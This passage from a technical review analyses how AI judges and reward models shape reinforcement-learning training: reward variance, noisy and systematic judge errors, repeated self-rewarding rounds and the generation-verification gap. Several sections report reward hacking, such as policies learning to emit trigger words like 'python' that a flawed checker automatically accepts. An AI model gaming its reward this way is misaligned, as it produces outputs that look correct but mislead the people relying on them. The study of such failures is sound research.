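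Here r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers. The right-hand form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Variance measures the size of these gaps regardless of whether the better answer scores higher, while accuracy measures only how often it does.

Suppose the gold standard ranks the four answers about the Moon in the order A, B, C, D. Three judges score them from 1 to 4. One policy writes each answer 25% of the time. A weaker policy writes A 1% of the time and each of the others 33% of the time.

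| Judge | Scores for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Variance, even policy | Variance, weaker policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Bunched | 4, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Scrambled | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 67% | 1.25 | 0.70 |

The spaced judge orders all six pairs correctly. Its mean score for the even policy is 2.5, and the squared distances from that mean (2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25) average to a variance of 1.25. The scrambled judge has the same variance for the even policy, but it puts B below C and D, so it orders only four of the six pairs correctly. The bunched judge has the highest variance for the even policy. It has by far the lowest for the weaker policy, because its only large gap separates A from the rest and the weaker policy hardly ever writes A.

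### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time. Let t_γ be the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by an amount γ. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}(r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π_0 is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The limit applies to the gold standard's reward as well as the judge's, and however accurate the judge is.

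The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

Each answer contributes to the update of the model's weights in proportion to its probability and to its score minus the average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all the likely answers score close to the average, their contributions are close to zero. An outstanding but unlikely answer also contributes little on average, because its low probability offsets its high score. The reward landscape is then nearly flat, as it would be for the weaker policy under the judge whose scores are bunched together.

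Razin and colleagues show that when reward variance is low, both the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are small, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. A small initial gradient alone would not be enough for the proof, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

The result gives only a minimum training time. The constant C depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. C shrinks with the square of the maximum length, so for long answers the guaranteed minimum may be far below the real training time. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

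### How an accurate judge can train a policy slowly

For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate judge under which the gold-standard reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. This judge ranks every answer correctly but keeps all its scores between 0 and 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. The variance of the scores is therefore at most 1/T², and the training time grows at least in proportion to T.

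A contrasting example is a judge that gives the top score to one good answer and low scores to all the others, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, this judge ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still improves quickly if it already writes the good answer reasonably often, because the large gap between that answer's score and the rest moves the policy toward it.

These judges are deliberately extreme, but the full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some judges train a policy quickly while others barely change it. Razin and colleagues don't recommend inaccurate judges, since more accurate ones are usually less open to reward hacking. Their theorem describes early training, before hacking sets in, and developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts to avoid hacking.

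The best judge also depends on the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and each of two judges rewards a different one. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the judge that rewards the first and hardly at all from the other. The result reverses for a policy with the opposite tendency, even if both policies start at the same average quality. A leaderboard that ranks judges without reference to a policy can't capture this.

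Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights, because picking a winner requires only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. The argument for compounding gains relies on a judge that picks better outputs also making the policy improve faster, and these results show that this isn't guaranteed. They don't establish how far the same problem affects DPO, which doesn't use the margin between the judge's scores.

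The proofs all assume gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The minimum-time theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but the comparisons between judges assume a "tabular" policy, in which each complete answer has its own adjustable number. Such a policy can't generalise, so learning that one clear explanation is good doesn't teach it that a similar explanation in slightly different words is also good.

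### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The reward model ArmoRM served as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts that came with answers from the starting policy instead of answers from a public dataset. They also made an artificial judge by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following:

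| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
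| Gold standard, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy three times with each signal. The compressed judge was perfectly accurate but raised the gold-standard reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold-standard reward faster than training on the gold standard itself, but this advantage was temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the gold-standard reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with accurate judges also tended to reach a given quality with less drift from the starting policy.

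After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the judge's own score and at 0.83 with the gain in the gold-standard reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gold-standard gain. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward signals, and Razin and colleagues note that the negative values are partly due to including the compressed judge.

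The five trained reward models rank in exactly the same order on variance as on accuracy for the policy's answers, so either property could explain why some worked better. The evidence that isolates variance comes from the compressed judge and the gold standard, which have perfect accuracy and low variance. The five models do show that measuring accuracy on answers other than the policy's own can mislead. The model that was most accurate on the dataset's answers, at 76.2%, was the least accurate of the five on the policy's. In these experiments, reward models that did well on the dataset's answers but poorly on the policy's trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

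A further experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward models had up to 8 billion parameters and the policies up to 3 billion. Different reward models produced the largest gold-standard gain for different policies. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold-standard reward didn't rise to match. The scrambled judge has the same weakness. It would move the weaker policy quickly, but partly from B towards C, which is worse.

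### Raising the variance

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 but adds no information. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such rescaling did not change the pattern. When scores are close together, errors from sampling can dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling amplifies those errors along with the signal. GRPO also rescales scores, separately for each prompt, by dividing by the standard deviation. The theorem covers the objective without this division, although some of the experiments used GRPO. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between scores, but regard the best method as an open question.

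*ReDit* (2025) cites the theorem to justify adding random noise to coarse rewards, and reports faster training and better results. But the theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because it assumes exact gradients, and noise that averages to zero cancels out of an exact gradient.

A finer scale could add information by distinguishing answers that would otherwise tie. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI judges either mark each rubric criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training settings and a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, ratings led to a higher average score in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed with the gold-standard labels less often than that judge's true-or-false verdicts did. Many of the test-score differences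 were about as small as the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for finer scales is modest.

*CoRPO* (2025) found the opposite. Using a 4-point scale instead of a 10-point one raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training. The paper suggests that the finer scale gave many small partial credits, which produced a weak signal for the policy. More levels help only if the judge can use them to mark differences that matter for the next update.

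### Random noise and errors with a pattern

Noise has its own theory for pass-or-fail rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a noisy checker by

$$J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of good answers it accepts and FPR the share of bad answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of good answers and 50% of bad ones has a J of 0.3. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model, any positive J eventually drives bad answers out, and noise only makes this take longer. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Their experiments on Python programming, with artificial noise added to the rewards, reproduced the change of direction at zero.

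Within a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report the scores from these experiments at a J of 0.3. The policy reached 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise.

This theory assumes that errors are random and don't depend on the answer's content. Lambert's rule of thumb suggests that AI judges don't fit this assumption, since their preferences are more biased than noisy. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. A policy can learn to produce a phrase or format that consistently triggers a scoring error, but it can't learn to trigger random ones. Predicting the effect of a judge's errors therefore requires knowing which answers it scores wrongly.

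### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Some of the same Princeton researchers took up that question in 2026. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, each answer y has a logit, the raw number from which the policy computes its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

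$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

An answer's logit rises if its score is above the policy's current average, and it rises faster if the policy already writes that answer often. Shang and colleagues derive several kinds of error from this:

| Judge's error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless | The answer doesn't attract probability |
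| Wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes | Harmless | The low probability shrinks its influence |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | Can help | The policy doesn't settle on it |
| Middling score for a bad answer the policy often writes | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
| Higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to prefer it, which is reward hacking |

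As an exception to the first entry, a low score does harm if it goes to the best answer. The second entry holds only for a limited training time, because the proof requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training. An error that is harmless in a short run could therefore matter in a long one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled arithmetic experiments that training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

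The helpful error is the least intuitive. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a bad one −1, and the policy writes them 1%, 93% and 6% of the time. The average reward is 0.694, so the best answer is 0.306 above average and the mediocre one 0.106 above. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to this difference times the answer's probability. That rate is 0.003 for the best answer and 0.099 for the mediocre one, about 32 times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to one, the mediocre answer's faster rise makes the best answer rarer, even though the judge scored every answer correctly.

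If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best answer's logit then rises at 0.020 and the mediocre answer's falls, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that using the correct score instead of the one with the error can delay training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. If p is the best answer's starting probability, reaching near-optimal quality takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most order p^(−1) with the error. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/p, so the best answer would have to start out ten trillion times rarer to raise it tenfold. The proof shows that helpful errors exist, but it doesn't by itself show that they make training much faster in practice.

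The example also shows a limit of the earlier theory. The signal with the error trains faster, even though its reward variance at the start is 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the correct scores. Shang and colleagues find the same in their general result. With correct scores, variance collapses partway through training, because the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time and so nearly all its answers score alike. Measuring variance only before training can therefore miss the point at which progress stops.

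Shang and colleagues' model makes stronger assumptions than the minimum-time theorem. It considers one prompt at a time, assumes exact gradients, and gives each answer a fixed list of features from which the policy computes its logit. In the main theorem, the answers share no features, so learning about one doesn't directly change another's logit. Shang and colleagues also study answers that do share features. If the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposing directions, the delay gets worse. If they are very similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be necessary to reach the best one.

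In an experiment with verifiable rewards, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When the policy started out much better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, which makes sense if the policy almost never meets both constraints by chance. Rubrics that give half marks for partly met criteria, such as Weng and colleagues', face the same trade-off.

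### Measuring accuracy by the harm of errors

Shang and colleagues used their categories to design a different accuracy measure. Each test example has a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more worse answers. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if the judge scores y⁺ above all the worse answers. Harm-aware accuracy also forgives the judge if every worse answer scores below the policy's average, r̄:

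$$\text{HAcc}=\text{share of examples with}\;\; \max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar r\}$$

If a judge scores the preferred answer 3 and a worse one 3.5, that is an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it is an error if the policy's answers average 2, but not if they average 5, because training would then push the policy away from both answers. Computing this average, r̄, requires sampling answers from the policy, so the same judge can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting examples by how likely the policy was to write their answers, so that errors on improbable answers counted less.

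To test these measures, they trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, each with 13 reward models and three runs per combination. ArmoRM was again the gold standard. They compared each measure's ranking of the reward models with the ranking by actual improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also typically lost less of the gain available from the best one than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. The results were similar on another dataset, with a different gold-standard reward model, and when a GPT model compared the finished policies' answers.

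Even with the improvement, correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation for a single policy must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any ranking-based measure to do much better.

The choice of test answers also mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench v2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's training prompts. Even a test with well-chosen answers can go out of date, because the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

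## Mathematical analysis of repeated rounds

The theorems about reward variance and harmful errors apply to one training run with a fixed judge, but the argument for compounding gains is about repeating the process. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how much the results of repeated training depend on the judge.

### A toy model

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the policy is right with probability q. In each round it writes two answers to each prompt. If one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2q(1−q), the judge picks the right one with probability p. If both are right or both wrong, the choice makes no difference. The policy then learns to be right as often as the picks were, so its new accuracy is q² + 2q(1−q)p, which simplifies to

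$$q_{\text{new}} = q + q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

The factor 2p − 1 is the judge's edge over a coin toss. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random and negative for one that is usually wrong. The factor q(1−q) is largest when q is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1, because the two answers then rarely differ.

| Judge's accuracy in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Policy at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
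|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| Improving: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.649 | 0.786 |
| Worsening: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.5005 |

All three policies look the same after one round, so a single-round experiment can't show which path a system is on. Rising scores over several rounds can't show this either, because the policy with the constant judge also improves every round, and its gains can even accelerate. For example, a policy that starts at 10% accuracy with a judge fixed at 0.6 gains 1.8 points, then 2.1, then 2.4, only because its answers differ more often as it improves.

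### Random and systematic errors

The judge's average accuracy is not enough to predict the outcome. Two judges can each pick correctly on 75% of the pairs that differ but make different kinds of errors. One might make its errors at random, while the other is always right on three quarters of the prompts and always wrong on the remaining quarter, which is the same in every round.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
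|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.742 | 0.838 | 1 |
| Same quarter of prompts always wrong | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.75 |

If the judge's errors are random, the right answer wins more often than it loses on every prompt, so the policy eventually learns all of them. If the errors are systematic, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 94% and 99.6% on the prompts the judge gets right, and falls to 25%, 6% and 0.4% on the rest. Tracking results for individual prompts would reveal the problem, because some would get steadily worse, but rechecking the judge's accuracy each round would not. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer become rare at the same rate in both groups of prompts, so the judge still scores exactly 75% on them.

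Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy checkers is a more realistic version of the random case, and the factor 2p − 1 corresponds to their J. Their model adds two limits. Training can't teach an answer to which the policy gives zero probability, however good the judge. And when a prompt has several right answers, the one that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the others, so variety falls even when accuracy rises. Their result that random noise affects only the speed of learning assumes there is no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the noise.

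The toy model treats every prompt separately, which makes its systematic judge look worse than some real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. The toy model predicts about 60% accuracy on the training questions and no general skill. But Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. The reversed questions were chosen at random, so the policy probably found no common feature that set them apart, and what it learned from the majority carried over. A judge's systematic errors do lasting damage when the policy can distinguish the misjudged prompts from the rest, as it could if they all concerned the same subject.

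Real systematic errors can also do more damage than the toy model allows. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, once one knows whether the answer is correct, it doesn't depend on the prompt or on the answer's content. Errors that do depend on them are systematic. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a perfect checker into which they introduced one kind of error at a time:

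- Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.
- Rejecting correct answers that used a common mathematical format also caused only a delay, because the policy learned to avoid the format.
- Accepting answers that were nearly correct stopped progress early. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all answers earned the same reward.
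- Accepting any output that contained a chosen word had effects that depended on the word.

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy for two of those words: 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" triggered an automatic pass, and 0.6% when "python" did. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and mostly continued to reason correctly, but with "python" it wrote something resembling code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output, and so unlearned the arithmetic. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

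A trigger of this kind works on every prompt, so the harm isn't limited to a fixed quarter of them. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for such errors comparable to the one for random errors.

### Convergence on the judge's beliefs

In the toy model, the policy ends up with the systematic judge's own accuracy. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ that relate inputs to an output. The model generates artificial data, a judge accepts or rejects each data point, and the model fits itself again to the accepted points. The judge has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts points that are close enough to what that belief predicts. After k rounds,

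$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1. The distance measured is the distance to the judge's belief, not to the truth. The noise disappears if the number of accepted points keeps growing, and the model then converges on θ_c.

Suppose the true value is 10, the judge's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the judge's. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, 11.75 and 11.375, so its error falls from 4 to about 1.4 and eventually levels off at 1. A model that starts at 10.2 moves to 10.6, 10.8 and 10.9, so the same judge that improved the first model makes this one worse each round. A stricter judge with the same estimate would move both models toward 11 faster.

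Early rounds can still help when the judge is biased, because rejecting erratic data reduces random error, and at first this reduction is larger than the error the bias adds. Yi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in an image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and then levelled off. The best score was 21.2 on a scale where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker judges, quality levelled off earlier or declined. Language has no single true set of coefficients, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, so for language models the theorem is only a guide to what may happen.

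### Sharpening

The judge in that experiment was trained on 60,000 images, and its verdicts passed some of that knowledge to the generator. A self-rewarding policy has no such source. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't gain information about the world by training on its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it might improve anyway. A model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Finding its most likely complete answer is intractable in the worst case, because there are too many possible answers to search, but calculating the probability of any given answer is easy. Self-training can do the search once, by sampling and scoring many answers, and store the result in the model's weights, a process the paper calls sharpening.

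Their theorems use the simplest possible self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities. If the new policy supplies the reward for the next round, a prompt with three possible answers might develop like this:

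| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| Y | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Z | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 98% if X is the right answer and falls from 30% to under 2% if Y is. The calculation is the same in both cases because it does not depend on which answer is correct.

This makes the model's confidence a systematic judge in the toy model's sense. It is right on prompts where the policy's most probable answer is right and wrong on all others, so accuracy tends towards the share of prompts where that answer is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's most common final answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Sharpening alone would therefore stop at about 74% and 27%. Those ceilings can be well above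 the starting accuracy, and learning on one problem can change the most probable answer to another problem. In another study they cite, rewarding agreement with the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same AIME questions from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the most likely answer is useful, but they offer some support for this. The small model Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones on mathematics problems. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) extends the analysis to a range of rewards that a model derives from itself, and finds that they all sharpen the model's initial distribution. This helps when the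 model's confidence matches correctness, but reinforces its errors when it does not.

The number of samples sharpening needs depends on the starting model. If the model's most likely answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs around a thousand samples to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to the average of one over the most likely answer's probability. Fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

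### A guarantee for self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues analyse one round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, take the same reward and prove what happens when the process repeats. In round t, the reward for answer y is

$$r_t(y|x)=\log \pi_t(y|x)$$

where π_t is the current policy. The policy writes n pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO trains it to match the difference in reward within each pair. The updated policy then supplies the rewards for the next round. This differs from Fu and colleagues' main inspiration, the system of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model grades its answers in writing. The theorem therefore covers a simplified relative of that system.

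Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where y* is the policy's own most likely answer to prompt x. This is the same average that governs the cost of sharpening. If the favourite answer always has a probability of one half, κ is 2, and if the policy is certain of every answer, κ is 1, the lowest possible value. Long answers can make it enormous. A favourite answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has an overall probability of about 0.0027%, which gives a κ of about 37,600.

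Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what one round can do. They count a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. In the hardest cases, whatever the algorithm,

$$\text{failure rate after one round} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here κ_0 is a property of the starting policy, |Π| is the number of policies the training could produce, and ≳ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A diffuse starting policy therefore needs many samples. If κ_0 log|Π| is about n, a single round can fail on a substantial share of prompts.

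The threshold of one half matters because models often generate text by taking the most likely token at each step. This method always finds the most likely complete answer if that answer has a probability above one half, but can miss it otherwise. Suppose a policy starts with "a" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, and starts with "b" 40% of the time and always ends the same way. The most likely complete answer starts with "b", at 40% against 30% for each alternative, but the method chooses "a" as the first token.

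The main theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than about

$$\frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad F_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of n, so four times as many samples per round roughly halve the error. The term S is permanent. The term F_T contains the starting policy's condition number and fades exponentially as the rounds accumulate. With n at 10,000, c at 0.01 and κ_0 at 50, the permanent term is 10 and the fading term goes from 7.1 to 2.1, 0.6 and 0.2 over four rounds.

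The proof shows that each round pulls κ towards a fixed value. Rewarding the policy's confident answers makes it more confident, which makes the next round's estimates more reliable. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In their account, the policy first becomes consistent with itself, and then its progress depends mainly on the number of samples.

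The theorem guarantees that the policy becomes more confident and consistent, but not that its answers become more correct. No gold standard appears in the reward, the condition number or the final bound. A policy that gave one wrong answer to each prompt with complete certainty would have a κ of 1 and a failure rate of zero. The conclusion that self-rewarding improves answers also requires Huang and colleagues' assumption that likely answers are good.

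The definitions also weaken the claim that repetition overcomes a poor start. Because c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the starting policy's, κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, and additional rounds can at most halve the bound. The permanent term also depends on the starting policy, through c. The theorem also assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout training, which rules out some of the instability it is meant to explain.

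### When the gap between generating and judging closes

A prompted judge might draw on knowledge that a model's answer probabilities miss. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a way to measure how much this could help. Their generation-verification gap is the rise in average quality from filtering or reweighting a policy's answers by the judge's scores:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=Q\big(f\text{ filtered by }g\big)-Q(f)$$

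Here f is the policy, g is the judge, and Q is average quality by the gold standard. In the toy model, the gap is exactly q(1−q)(2p−1). One round improves the policy by the gap, minus any quality lost in learning to imitate the filtered answers. The definition of the gap separates the value of judging from side effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the required answer format.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models in several families and had models score them. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap when they judged themselves, even though they solved some problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computation spent on pretraining, at least for some ways of prompting the judge. Whether judging was easier than generating also depended on the task:

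- On factual trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size. A model that lacked the fact could not recognise it either.
- On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models gained. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, while its smaller relatives gained nothing.

The sudoku result weakens the first step in the argument for compounding gains, because a particular model can lack the skill to check a task even when the task is easy to check in principle. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that Song and colleagues mostly had models judge their own answers and studied only models without post-training, so the exact pattern may differ for finished assistants.

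Song and colleagues varied the policy and the judge separately. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger policy narrowed it because its mistakes are harder to detect. As the policy improves, the judge therefore has to improve too to keep the gains constant. In the toy model, a policy at 50% accuracy gains five points from a judge that is right 60% of the time, but a policy at 90% accuracy needs a judge that is right 78% of the time for the same gain. When models trained repeatedly on their own verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever their size.

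Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this closing with a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E$$

U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. Lower is better. E grows with the gap between them and drives both down, at speeds set by α and β. If E is a linear function of the gap, both uncertainties fall exponentially towards a limit, and the total improvement in ordinary answers is

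$$\frac{G_0-G_\infty}{1-\beta/\alpha}$$

where G_0 is the initial gap and G_∞ the final one. The ratio β/α expresses the disagreement about compounding in a single number. If the judged answers never improve, the ratio is 0 and the policy gains only what the gap closes by. If they improve half as fast as ordinary answers, the policy gains twice as much, and at nine tenths the speed it gains ten times as much. If they kept pace, the gap would never close and the improvement would have no limit.

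Sun and colleagues assume that β is smaller than α, so their equations describe saturation without proving that it must happen. The exponential curves fit their measurements on several models, which supports the assumption for the methods they tried. But like Fu and colleagues, they measure capability by the model's own uncertainty, which can fall while its answers stay wrong.

The gap between recognising and producing correct answers can reopen after it closes, sometimes because the model has become worse at answering. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models from four families 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, so a gap opened, and it usually closed as they mastered both. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged recall more than recognition,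 which reopened the gap. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct, so they would keep approving outdated answers if used as judges.

These findings seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' near-zero gap on trivia, but the two teams measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly showed the model a candidate answer and asked whether it was correct. Song and colleagues had the model filter its own answers, which is the measure that matters for self-rewarding. A model that would recognise the right answer but never writes it has a gap by Davidson and colleagues' measure but gains nothing from filtering its own answers.

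Training the judge as well as the policy may reopen the gap more usefully. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that after gains from ordinary training with verifiable rewards had levelled off, training the policy on feedback from a trained judge improved it by a further 30%. The policy kept part of this gain when it worked without the judge. The paper proposes repeating the process in rounds, training each new judge on harder attempts from the improved policy.

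Outside checks can also supply what the model's own verdicts lack, and they may not need to cover every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards agreement with the majority answer only if that answer passes a check in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers. In another study they cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

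## Experiments that compare judges by the models they train

Comparing judges by the policies they train requires measuring the quality of many policies at many points in training. Human raters would make this very expensive, so most such experiments let a strong model stand in for the truth. They follow four steps:
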